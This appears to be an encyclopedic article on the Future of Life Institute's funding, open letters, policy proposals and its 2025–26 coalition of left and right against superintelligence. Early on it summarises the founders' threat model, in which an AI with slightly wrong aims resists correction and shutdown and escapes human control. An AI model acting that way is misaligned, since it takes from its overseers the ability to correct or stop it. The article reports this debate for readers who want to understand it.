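# The Future of Life Institute's campaign on existential risk from AI and its work with politicians of left and right

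## The Future of Life Institute, its money and its early campaigns

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced artificial intelligence. Five people founded it in 2014. For its first decade it worked mostly through scientists, holding conferences for AI researchers, funding safety research and publishing open letters with well-known signatories. In 2025 it began to build a much wider US alliance of conservatives, progressives, trade unions and religious groups to support a prohibition on superintelligence and a longer list of demands on AI companies.

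An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A nuclear war, for example, would be an existential catastrophe only if civilisation never recovered. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research and persuasion. The Institute also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, but AI has come to dominate its agenda because superintelligence might cause an existential catastrophe.

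### Founders, leaders and purpose

Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded the Institute with Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the internet calling service Skype; Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher who later worked at the laboratory DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, later a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. They launched it at MIT in May 2014 with a panel on the benefits and risks of future technology, which the actor Alan Alda moderated. Volunteers ran the organisation at first and Krakovna coordinated them, according to the Institute's *About us* page.

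Aguirre is now President and CEO, and Tegmark is chair. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page lists 38 staff, 20 of them in policy, and the board still consists of the five founders. The newer job titles include "U.S. Faith Liaison" and "Labor Outreach and Coalition Builder". The Institute has offices in California, Washington, Brussels and London.

The Institute's description of its purpose has also changed. The older wording, still on the *About us* page, describes steering technology away from extreme risks and "towards benefiting life". In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the mission is now to "advocate for a human future", with advanced AI singled out. On the same page, the Institute flatly denies belonging to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, or to longtermism, the view that the far future should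 weigh heavily in present decisions. It did have early links to effective altruism, though they fall short of membership. Krakovna and Aguirre spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2015, and the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry records $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement.

The founders mainly fear that people will lose control of AI. People dominate other animals through intelligence, not strength, and a machine that planned and invented better than people would have the same kind of advantage over them. Developers train modern AI systems on data and rewards instead of writing their aims line by line, and cannot yet check with confidence what aims a system has picked up. Nearly any aim is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to shut the system down, so a machine whose aims were only slightly wrong would have a reason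 to resist correction. By the time people noticed, they might be unable to correct it. Competition makes this worse, because a company that stops to check may lose to one that does not. Aguirre sums up the outcome as "the machines are going to be in charge". Researchers dispute several of these steps, especially whether training will produce systems with stable aims of their own and whether people would lose control too suddenly to recover it.

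### The money

Tallinn and Elon Musk both invested early in DeepMind, the London company that Google later bought. Fortune (2020) reported that this experience first made them worry that superhuman AI might destroy the human race. In January 2015, Musk announced a gift of $10 million to the Institute for a programme of research grants. Tallinn has also given money, and is the only donor with a vote on the board.

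The Institute started small. The investigative newsroom ProPublica republishes its tax filings on a page titled *Future Of Life Institute*, which lists contributions of between $2.1 million and $3.3 million a year from 2015 to 2019, and under half a million in 2020. The Institute took in about $13.5 million over its first seven years, and Musk's pledge made up most of that if all of it passed through the Institute's accounts. It reported no spending on salaries in any of those years.

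In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made what the Institute calls a large and unconditional donation. Press reports put the resulting endowment at about $665.8 million. The Institute's tax filing for that year lists total contributions of $670.5 million, nearly 1,400 times the 2020 figure. The yearly sums in the table come from ProPublica up to 2024 and from the audited accounts in the Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025.

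| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

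The Institute had less to spend than the gift's headline value suggests. It reported net losses on the sale of assets of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022, together almost a third of its contributions in the year of the gift. After expenses of $379.0 million in 2022, it had less than $12 million in net assets.

The accounts for 2025 offer a likely explanation. The Institute received $45.2 million that year, all but about $37,000 of it from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit with Aguirre on its board. The Institute says it covers the gap between its fundraising income and its spending from "funds functioning as an endowment". It seems that a good part of Buterin's gift moved to sister organisations and is now coming back as grants. If so, the Institute's own balance sheet is a poor guide to the wealth behind it.

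This arrangement supports the Future of Life Institute's claim that no outside donor steers it. Buterin has no role in its decisions. On its *Finances* page, the Institute reports more than 1,800 donations since its founding and says it refuses money from governments, large technology companies and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. The policy names Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which is owned by Musk, the Institute's first big donor. The number of donations is weaker evidence of independence, because small donors supply almost nothing. On an earlier version of the page, the Institute put its 2024 income from individual and new donors at $85,000. An organisation funded this way can take unpopular positions without losing its budget. It also has little financial need for members, and nobody outside the board can easily hold it to account.

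The institute's spending rose from $17.4 million to $46.2 million in 2025. It gave $26.7 million of that in grants to other charities and spent $6.5 million on contracts and professional fees. It also spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, roughly three times as much as the year before, and $5.0 million on staff.

The Institute received bad publicity in January 2023, when the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that it had offered a $100,000 grant to a foundation set up by the far-right online newspaper *Nya Dagbladet*. Tegmark replied that the Institute had learned of the newspaper's positions only during checks some months after the offer, and had then immediately revoked it.

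### What the law allows

The Institute is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It pays no federal income tax on its charitable income, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, the law restricts its political activity. Lobbying, meaning attempts to influence legislation, may not form a "substantial part" of its activities. The law doesn't define that phrase with a number, so many charities choose an alternative test under section 501(h), which sets a numerical limit.

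Under the 501(h) test, a charity may spend on lobbying 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its yearly spending on charitable purposes, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000, and 5 percent of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. It may use no more than a quarter of that allowance to urge the public to press legislators about a bill. A charity that overspends pays a tax of 25 percent on the excess, and one that does so persistently can lose its tax exemption. A charity reaches the $1 million limit when it spends $17 million a year, which is about what the Institute spent in 2024. The Institute's much bigger 2025 budget would not have raised its lobbying limit under this test.

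Much political work does not legally count as lobbying. A charity may spend any amount on publishing policy research, making a film about killer robots, writing an open letter to companies or testifying at a legislative committee's written request.

The rules on elections are stricter, and a 501(c)(3) charity may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, either with money or with statements in its name. It may register voters and inform them about issues, as long as it favours no candidate. A charity whose leaders want to do more usually works alongside a separate 501(c)(4) organisation. That organisation can lobby without limit and take some part in elections, but its donors get no charitable deduction.

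### Letters, principles and films

The Institute began by seeking public agreement among scientists. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it brought about 80 AI researchers, executives and scholars in economics, law and ethics to Puerto Rico. Conn (2015), reviewing the year in the Institute's newsletter, recalled that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, and that by the end "essentially everyone" there had signed an open letter in favour of research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands more signed later, among them Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter was deliberately easy to sign, since signatories endorsed a list of research topics and did not ask any company to refrain from anything.

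Musk's $10 million funded a grant programme for research on AI safety. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 the Institute awarded $7 million to 37 of them, with some of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. The Institute describes the programme as the first in AI safety to use peer review. The grants probably had a more lasting effect on the research field than the rest of the Institute's early work, because they paid academics to work on a subject that many colleagues had regarded as science fiction.

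Later that July a second letter made a concrete demand, a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Conn counted over 3,000 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 from other people. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook signed. They risked little by signing, since neither of their companies relied on weapons for its income.

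In January 2017 the Institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, and drew up the Asilomar AI Principles from the discussions there. The 23 principles cover subjects from research funding to the distant future. Under one, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety; under another, superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity rather than one state or organisation. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technique behind modern AI, both signed. On its *Our history* page, the Institute describes the principles as among the most influential of their kind and says that California "unanimously" adopted legislation supporting them in August 2018. The measure was a resolution and placed no duty on any company. The principles may have had some influence on later documents, such as those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation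 and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. Nobody was in charge of checking whether the signatories kept to the principles, which clearly weakened them as a restraint on developers.

The campaign against autonomous weapons was the Institute's first attempt to reach the general public. In November 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of small drones that hunt and kill people, and diplomats watched it that month at a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons in Geneva. The Institute says the film has had more than 100 million views. In June 2018 it published a pledge, which now has over 5,000 signatures, that people must never let a machine decide whether to kill someone. Musk signed it, as did the DeepMind founders Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. A second film came out in 2021, and in April 2024 Tallinn gave the opening speech at an international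 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna. By the end of that year there was still no treaty against them.

The Institute gathered the support of 3,700 scientists in 100 countries, including 30 Nobel laureates, for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states adopted at the United Nations in July 2017. No country that possesses nuclear weapons has joined it. The parallel is uncomfortable for the Institute's AI campaign, since a ban on a powerful technology achieves little if those building it don't join.

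### The pause letter of March 2023

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public. About a week later the Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, its first letter asking AI companies to stop something they were doing. The signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would develop shared safety rules for the design of advanced AI, which independent experts would audit. The letter's proposals for lawmakers included new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes, and ways of marking AI-made content.

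Musk, Wozniak and Bengio signed, as did the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang and Emad Mostaque, head of the AI company Stability AI. Their aims differed. Bengio explicitly endorsed the six-month pause at a press conference, while Mostaque said he did not think it was the best idea. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, was worried mainly about AI-generated propaganda and thought that "the letter isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". Musk predicted that the leading developers would ignore it.

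Musk was right about that, as none of the leading companies announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 at the time, but he presented this as OpenAI's own schedule, not a response to the letter. In July Musk publicly launched his own AI company, xAI, and in December Google released its Gemini models as rivals to GPT-4. The demand was also difficult to apply in practice, because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and the computing power used to train it secret, so outsiders could not measure whether another system in training was "more powerful".

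In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign a different statement, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They were willing to call the danger serious but not to pause for six months because of it.

The sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, with other researchers. They objected to its use in support of a warning about digital minds that might escape human control. In their view, talk of future minds drew attention away from the harm companies were already doing by building products on other people's work without consent, relying on badly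 paid labour, and spreading biased or false text. They also thought it flattered the industry by making its products sound more powerful than they were. Mitchell said the letter promoted priorities that suited the Institute's supporters, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Tegmark replied that short-term and long-term risks both deserved to be taken seriously, and his reply had some merit. The letter had passages on propaganda and lost jobs, and some people, like Marcus, signed because of those problems. Several of its requests to lawmakers, especially the one on liability, would have applied to systems already in use. But the critics had the stronger argument about the central demand. A halt to training systems beyond GPT-4 would have left GPT-4 on the market and resolved none of Mitchell and Gebru's complaints about it. This also mattered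 for the Institute's later alliances, because a parent or worker with a grievance about an existing AI product had little to gain from the pause.

The Institute appears to have acted on some of this. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, supporting three American policies that addressed "present and future AI harms". The discussion of danger in its current FAQ begins with harm to children, addiction and lost jobs, then turns to superintelligence.

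### In Washington, 2020 to 2024

By the summer of 2023, Congress was paying more attention to AI. In *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)*, a list of bills compiled at George Washington University, Lenhart (2023) described the framing of "near-term risks" and "existential risks" as the major shift of the preceding months. The pause letter, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the statement that the company heads signed in May 2023 may each have contributed to that shift, but the timing alone is not enough to separate their effects.

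The Institute had been lobbying in Washington for some time by then, on less dramatic matters. Organisations that hire lobbyists must disclose the bills and the branches of government they work on. Seven of the bills in the Institute's filings appear in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute*:

- the Consolidated Appropriations Act for 2021, a general spending law;
- three bills to fund commerce, justice and science agencies in 2022 and 2023;
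- the Senate and House versions of a large package on technological competition with China, both under the name United States Innovation and Competition Act of 2021;
- H.R. 4346, listed under the name Supreme Court Security Funding Act of 2022, which Congress in the end used as the vehicle for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, on semiconductor factories and research.

These seven bills were mostly about money for research and for agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the government's voluntary guidance on AI risk. None was meant to restrain AI developers. Lobbying for science funding was normal work for a science charity, and sensible when Congress had no serious AI safety bill to fight over. All seven had Democratic sponsors, so the named bills give no sign of work with Republican sponsors. They are little evidence of the Institute's sympathies,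 however, since each bill started in a chamber that Democrats controlled at the time, and the leaders of the majority normally introduce spending bills.

A separate page of ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists a second engagement, which targeted the House of Representatives and had "artificial intelligence policy issues" as its only stated subject. Four lobbyists worked on it, including a former assistant to two Democratic senators. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* page names the law firm Dentons as the Institute's lobbyist and reports filings totaling about $450,000 up to March 2026. That is less than one percent of what the Institute spent in 2025 alone.

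*Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, an analysis by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023. Technology firms made up only 16 percent of the clients, and the rest came from a broad range of other industries. The Future of Life Institute, a small nonprofit with one law firm, could not match them in meetings with congressional staff.

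The Institute did have leaders with standing. In October 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited Tegmark to one of the "AI Insight Forums", closed sessions at which selected senators heard from outside experts. In April 2024 Tegmark briefed members of the House task force on AI about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound and video of real people. According to the Institute, he was the first leader from a civil society group to brief them.

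By the end of 2024 this access had not produced a federal law requiring safety tests of advanced AI before release. The main federal rule on the most powerful models was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required their developers to report safety test results to the government. A president can cancel such an order without Congress, and Donald Trump had promised to do so in the campaign he won in November 2024. Abroad, the Institute had pressed successfully for the European Union's AI Act to cover general-purpose models such as GPT-4. In California it had backed SB 1047, a safety bill for large models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

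The scientists and executives who signed the Institute's letters could get an idea into the newspapers and a speaker into a closed Senate session, but they could not threaten a legislator's seat, and several of them ran the companies that any law would have to restrain. Almost nobody in the campaign represented people who might vote on the issue. The exception was the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, which the Institute had started in January 2024 with groups including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Artist's Rights Alliance and the Christian Partnership, a religious group. These allies had joined over fake images and voices, and the Institute did not yet have a similar alliance on superintelligence.

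## The Institute's case for uniting left and right

In 2025 the Institute's leaders began looking for allies who could threaten legislators' seats. They argue that AI companies will not stop racing one another on their own, and that scientists and other experts have warned Congress for years without getting a binding law. They also argue that most voters in both parties want rules on AI, so an alliance that represents those voters and includes no AI company might force politicians to act. Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and the policy staff have made this case in parts, across an essay, interviews, a debate and press statements, and some parts are better supported than others.

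### From a race among companies to pressure on Congress

In *Keep the Future Human*, revised in March 2025, Aguirre (2023) describes the AI race between companies, and between the United States and China, as a trap. He sees four ways it could end: an agreement or an outside force stops it; one side wins and stops everyone else; the racers destroy each other's ability to continue; or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks a side that looked likely to win would provoke an attack from nuclear-armed rivals who expected to lose. If several arrived together, none would have taken the time to make its machines controllable. That leaves an agreement or an outside force. A company that stopped alone would only give a competitor the lead, so he argues that governments have to stop the companies and then agree to restrain each other.

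The part about companies fits what has happened since 2023. None of the leading developers paused when the Institute asked them to. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a US-led standards body that would vet the most advanced models before release and slow the industry if needed. He would have little use for such a body if he thought his company could safely slow down alone. The part about war is much more speculative. It assumes that rival states would recognise a breakthrough in time and would rather attack than bargain or steal the technology.

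Aguirre's essay assumed that governments could be the outside force, but by 2026 he had lost faith in the US government. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), an article for the technology news site The Verge, reports his view that it was the only body besides "the overall mass of humanity" that could have controlled the companies, and that it was now backing them and wanted them unrestrained. If he is right, better arguments in Washington are not enough, and the campaign has to give politicians a reason to fear doing nothing.

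The Institute's staff still press other governments and the companies directly. In September 2026, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, the Institute's director of policy, Mark Brakel (2026), responded to a joint statement by heads of state. He wanted immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build better AI systems. This fits Aguirre's view of the race, because Brakel asked for outside pressure rather than relying on the companies' goodwill.

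The claim about experts rests on past experience. Over about ten years, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading influential institutions that AI posed an existential risk. The money helped train people who found jobs in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government, but it did not produce a federal safety law. Tegmark, one of 23 experts at the Senate forum in October 2023, had already warned there that lawmakers were acting too slowly, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*.

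The claim is weaker outside Congress. Experts had some success in Brussels, and Aguirre himself credits the European Union's AI Act with reducing some risks, though it took effect about three and a half years after it was proposed. He blames industry opposition for the failures elsewhere. He writes in a note that companies claim to favour reasonable regulation but oppose nearly every specific proposal, including SB 1047 in California. He thinks the main thing missing is "political and social will", and expects it to come from either an intense effort by advocacy groups or a serious disaster caused by AI. He hopes for the former. In another note he complains that nearly all of humanity has been left out of the discussion, and urges the many groups that AI will affect to demand a place in it. This was close to a plan for the coalition, whose members met about ten months later.

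The Institute relies on polls, released with its two main texts of 2025 and 2026, in which majorities of voters in both parties backed strict rules on AI. But people may want rules for reasons that have little to do with the founders' fears. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Many people would probably have agreed with a campaign about extinction alone when asked, but few would have cared enough to call their senator. The Institute needed allies whose members already had a grievance, and it needed to take that grievance seriously.

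Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a large union, explained to Nguyen most clearly how such an alliance is supposed to work. She said the AFT might push for child safety on its own, but could put only limited pressure on lawmakers. Lawmakers would become nervous if it acted together with other unions, religious organisations and some allies on the other side of the aisle. She called this a "key demanding coalition". A Republican senator can ignore a teachers' union that was never going to support him, but will find it harder to ignore the same demand from a union and an evangelical church in his own state.

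Tegmark thinks the pressure is working. In *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, Cirrone (2026) reported his view that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, after a Senate briefing for both parties and a conference that featured Sanders, a left-wing independent senator, and Bannon, a former Trump strategist who hosts the show *War Room*. This attention does not guarantee a vote on a bill. Nguyen noted that the alliance does not translate easily into elections, partly because the Institute, as a 501(c)(3) charity, cannot support candidates, although it does pay for issue advertising. Joe Allen, who covered technology for Bannon's show, told Nguyen that no amount of money or social engineering would create a mass movement, and that it was only possible to inspire one.

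Aguirre's own essay raises a further difficulty, because it calls for at least the United States and China each to decide against superintelligence, and American churches and unions have no power over the Chinese government. He would still start in the United States, with oversight and liability, and build towards a treaty. This order is reasonable because several of the leading developers are American and no treaty is likely without American support, but the alliance can deliver only the domestic part of the plan.

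### What Aguirre would have governments do

The "gates" that Aguirre wants to close lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and, beyond it, to superintelligence. He defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. He avoids the usual definition, human-level AI, because nobody can say which human or skill to measure against. A self-driving car is autonomous but has a narrow task, and a system that plays the board game Go better than any person is extremely capable at only one thing. He thinks people can manage systems with one of these properties and, with effort, those with two. A machine with all three could replace people wholesale, and could improve itself until nobody understood what it was doing.

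His plan for keeping the gates closed has four parts, and the first two concern computing power, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developers would have to report any model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and operate, or that ran faster than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. Governments would then forbid anything above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in total or 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. The limit on the total is meant to keep a system from becoming too powerful, and the limit on speed is meant to keep it from acting too fast for people to follow.

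Aguirre equates the reporting speed to about a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the maximum speed would take about a hundred thousand. A computer running at the maximum speed would use up the maximum total in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or just under four months. When he published these numbers in March 2025, no system yet trained had reached the maximum total.

Compute is a suitable basis for a ban because inspectors can count it and few firms make the hardware. One company, ASML, builds the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of those chips. Manufacturers could also build controls into each chip. A chip might work only while its owner held a renewable licence. It might also have to prove its location by answering a coded message from a station. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough answer would show that the chip was close to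 the station.

Aguirre concedes that the limits would become less effective over time. He cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If progress in general AI were equally fast, after five years 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would let a developer do what had once taken nearly a hundred times as much compute. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or rely on something else, so the caps are best understood as a way to gain time.

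The other two parts of the plan would last longer. The first is strict liability, under which a court can hold a developer responsible for harm without proof of carelessness, as American law does for the transport of explosives. Aguirre would apply it to systems with all three dangerous properties, make every firm in the supply chain liable, and in some cases expose executives to criminal charges. Developers could qualify for a "safe harbour" of ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or otherwise under control. The second part is licensing, probably by a new agency. At the lowest tier a developer would only have to notify the agency, and at the highest it would have to give a quantitative guarantee of safety before it began to build.

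The gates would still allow "Tool AI", meaning systems that lack at least one of the three properties and stay under human control. Aguirre thinks these systems could deliver most of what people want from AI. His favourite example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which used about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4. He admits that cures for some diseases would take longer without AGI and calls that "a real cost". He also admits that the boundary is imperfect, because a system that is both general and very capable may be easy to turn into an autonomous one.

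Tool AI may have been the essay's most politically useful idea. It let people oppose superintelligence without opposing technology, which matters to conservatives who like enterprise and to patients who want cures. When the Institute published its next statement, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt all made the same distinction in defending it.

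### Tegmark's "FDA for AI"

Since at least 2023, Tegmark has wanted AI to be regulated like new medicines, which a company may not sell in the United States until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the benefits outweigh the harms. MIT News quotes his call in TIME magazine to "follow biotech's example". Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who signed the pause letter, suggested a similar idea at a congressional hearing in 2023. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute officially proposed the idea in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), asking governments to treat AI like every other high-impact industry.

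In late 2025, Tegmark explained how the agency would work in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira. The government would list harms that society will not accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. A developer would have to give quantitative evidence that its system would not cause them. Experts with no financial stake in the company would weigh the harms against the benefits and approve the system or send it back. Companies could meet the standard however they liked. His model was the nuclear industry, where, he said, a company has to calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years before it may start building. He expected companies to compete to pass and their safety researchers to gain status, as has happened in the drug industry.

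His opponent, Dean Ball, had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball first objected that a law against superintelligence must define it, and that any definition would cover systems people want, such as one that solved the open problems of mathematics and sped up science without endangering anyone. Tegmark replied that his law would need only the list of harms, not a definition. That avoids the drafting problem, but the test would be hard to pass. Engineers can calculate the risk of a reactor failing because they know how reactors work. Nobody can yet do the same for a machine that is smarter than its examiners, so a strict agency would have to refuse every application. Tegmark would probably accept that result, since he says a company that cannot make its case should come back when it can.

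Ball also doubted that such an agency would keep to catastrophic risks. AI affects almost every trade, and the people it threatens would press the regulator to act on their own complaints, for example with a rule that a model must not cause job losses. Incumbents could then use the agency as a "cudgel" against useful change. Ball wanted standards to grow out of experience and lawsuits, as they did for cars, though he conceded that lawsuits are a poor remedy for extreme risks. Tegmark agreed about cars but said that learning from mistakes is the wrong method for a technology with which a single mistake could end everything. Ball's worry that the agency would go beyond catastrophic risks is harder for Tegmark to dismiss, because his allies now include unions and other groups with economic complaints.

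The comparison with medicines also overlooks harm done before release. A drug harms people who take it, but an AI system that escaped control might do harm while still in the laboratory, so permission to release it would come too late. Aguirre's licences cover development for this reason, and Tegmark's reactor example fits the danger better than his drug example. The Institute has since moved in the same direction. On 4 December 2026 it published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposed bill by Hamza Chaudhry of its policy staff. The bill would require independent safety tests before the systems it covers are "used or deployed", and would ban the most dangerous outright.

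Shibu (2026) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, came out in favour of FDA-style approval in October 2026. Hassabis's rival plan is modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is paid for by them. Both plans involve tests before release, but they differ over who would employ the examiners, which is one of the Institute's main concerns.

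### The superintelligence statement

The Institute published its superintelligence statement on 22 October 2025. The 2023 pause letter had included a deadline, a technical threshold and a list of proposals for lawmakers, and critics attacked all three. The new statement was a single sentence of thirty words. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". In its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; now dated March 2026), the Institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

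The scientific condition gives scientists a veto, so the companies' own assurances would not be enough. The public condition gives voters one too, which drug approval does not, since the FDA does not ask them whether they want a new drug. The reasoning is that superintelligence would change everyone's life, so even a perfectly safe version would need their consent. A bishop or a union official with no view on the technical problem can sign for that reason alone.

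The statement has no procedure for deciding whether either condition has been met. It doesn't define who counts as a scientist, how large a majority makes a consensus, or whether "the public" means Americans or everyone. Ball argued that researchers may have to build at least large parts of such a system before they can learn whether it is safe. A complete ban on development could then prevent the research needed to lift it. An exemption for research would give a small licensed group sole control of the technology, which Ball also considered dangerous. The statement's brevity obscured these problems and probably made it easier to sign.

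Even the word "prohibition" meant different things to different signatories. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, signed and then said this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Moore, who also signed, called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. Russell would presumably support building such machines once somebody had shown how to control them, but Moore might not.

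The Institute appears to have chosen the signatories carefully for political balance. They included Bannon and Glenn Beck, two of the best-known broadcasters on the American right, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under both George W. Bush and Obama, so neither party could easily call him an opponent. The clergy included Moore, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio gave the list scientific credibility, and the musician will.i.am and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex helped it reach people who do not follow technology policy.

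*Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, an article on the news site Transformer, singled out Moore as one of the most notable names because he had been among Donald Trump's earliest supporters and was now at odds with a White House that dismissed existential risk. (The Institute funds Transformer's publisher.) A name like his matters more to the strategy than another Nobel laureate's would have, because the Institute had been collecting scientists' signatures for ten years and a Republican congressman had no particular reason to fear opposing those scientists.

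Still, these people signed as individuals. None of those named in the press release sat in Congress, and Rice's signature did not commit the Democrats to anything. To apply the kind of pressure Weingarten described, the Institute needed organisations with members, which would want something in return.

### New Orleans, January 2026

The Institute brought its prospective allies together at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026, having tried the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan. Tegmark invited people personally, in some cases after months of conversation, and according to Nguyen the 90 or so guests did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it or who was there. The secrecy meant that a conservative scholar and a progressive organiser could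 find out whether they agreed before either had to explain to supporters why they had met.

The organisers' web page for the meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has since made the mixture visible. The names include:

- from the right, two researchers from the Heritage Foundation, the executive editor of the journal *American Affairs*, and Allen, as technology editor of *War Room*;
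- from the left and the civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union, Common Cause, the Roosevelt Institute and the Progressive Democrats of America, which had urged Sanders to run for president;
- from organised labour, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation;
- from religious life, a rabbi, an assistant pastor and the head of AI governance at the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints;
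- from parents' groups, Joann Bogard, whose 15-year-old son died in 2019 attempting a "choking challenge" that had spread on social media.

Left and right were not evenly represented. The page lists only a handful of people from plainly conservative organisations, against more than a dozen from progressive, consumer and civil liberties groups. About twenty came from organisations that work on AI safety, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI US, and another dozen were the Institute's own staff. People who already feared superintelligence made up roughly a third of the participants, which makes the agreement on that subject less surprising but can't explain the agreement on everything else.

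The Institute deliberately kept the large AI companies out. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, told Nguyen that at other conferences the companies' view always came to dominate because of their size and money. This was a break with the 2017 Asilomar conference, whose principles Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed. Aguirre said that his former colleagues now ran corporations and were trying to beat their rivals to AGI. However, the organisers' page does list the heads of two small AI firms, Servitium AI and Conjecture, whose head, Connor Leahy, campaigns against superintelligence.

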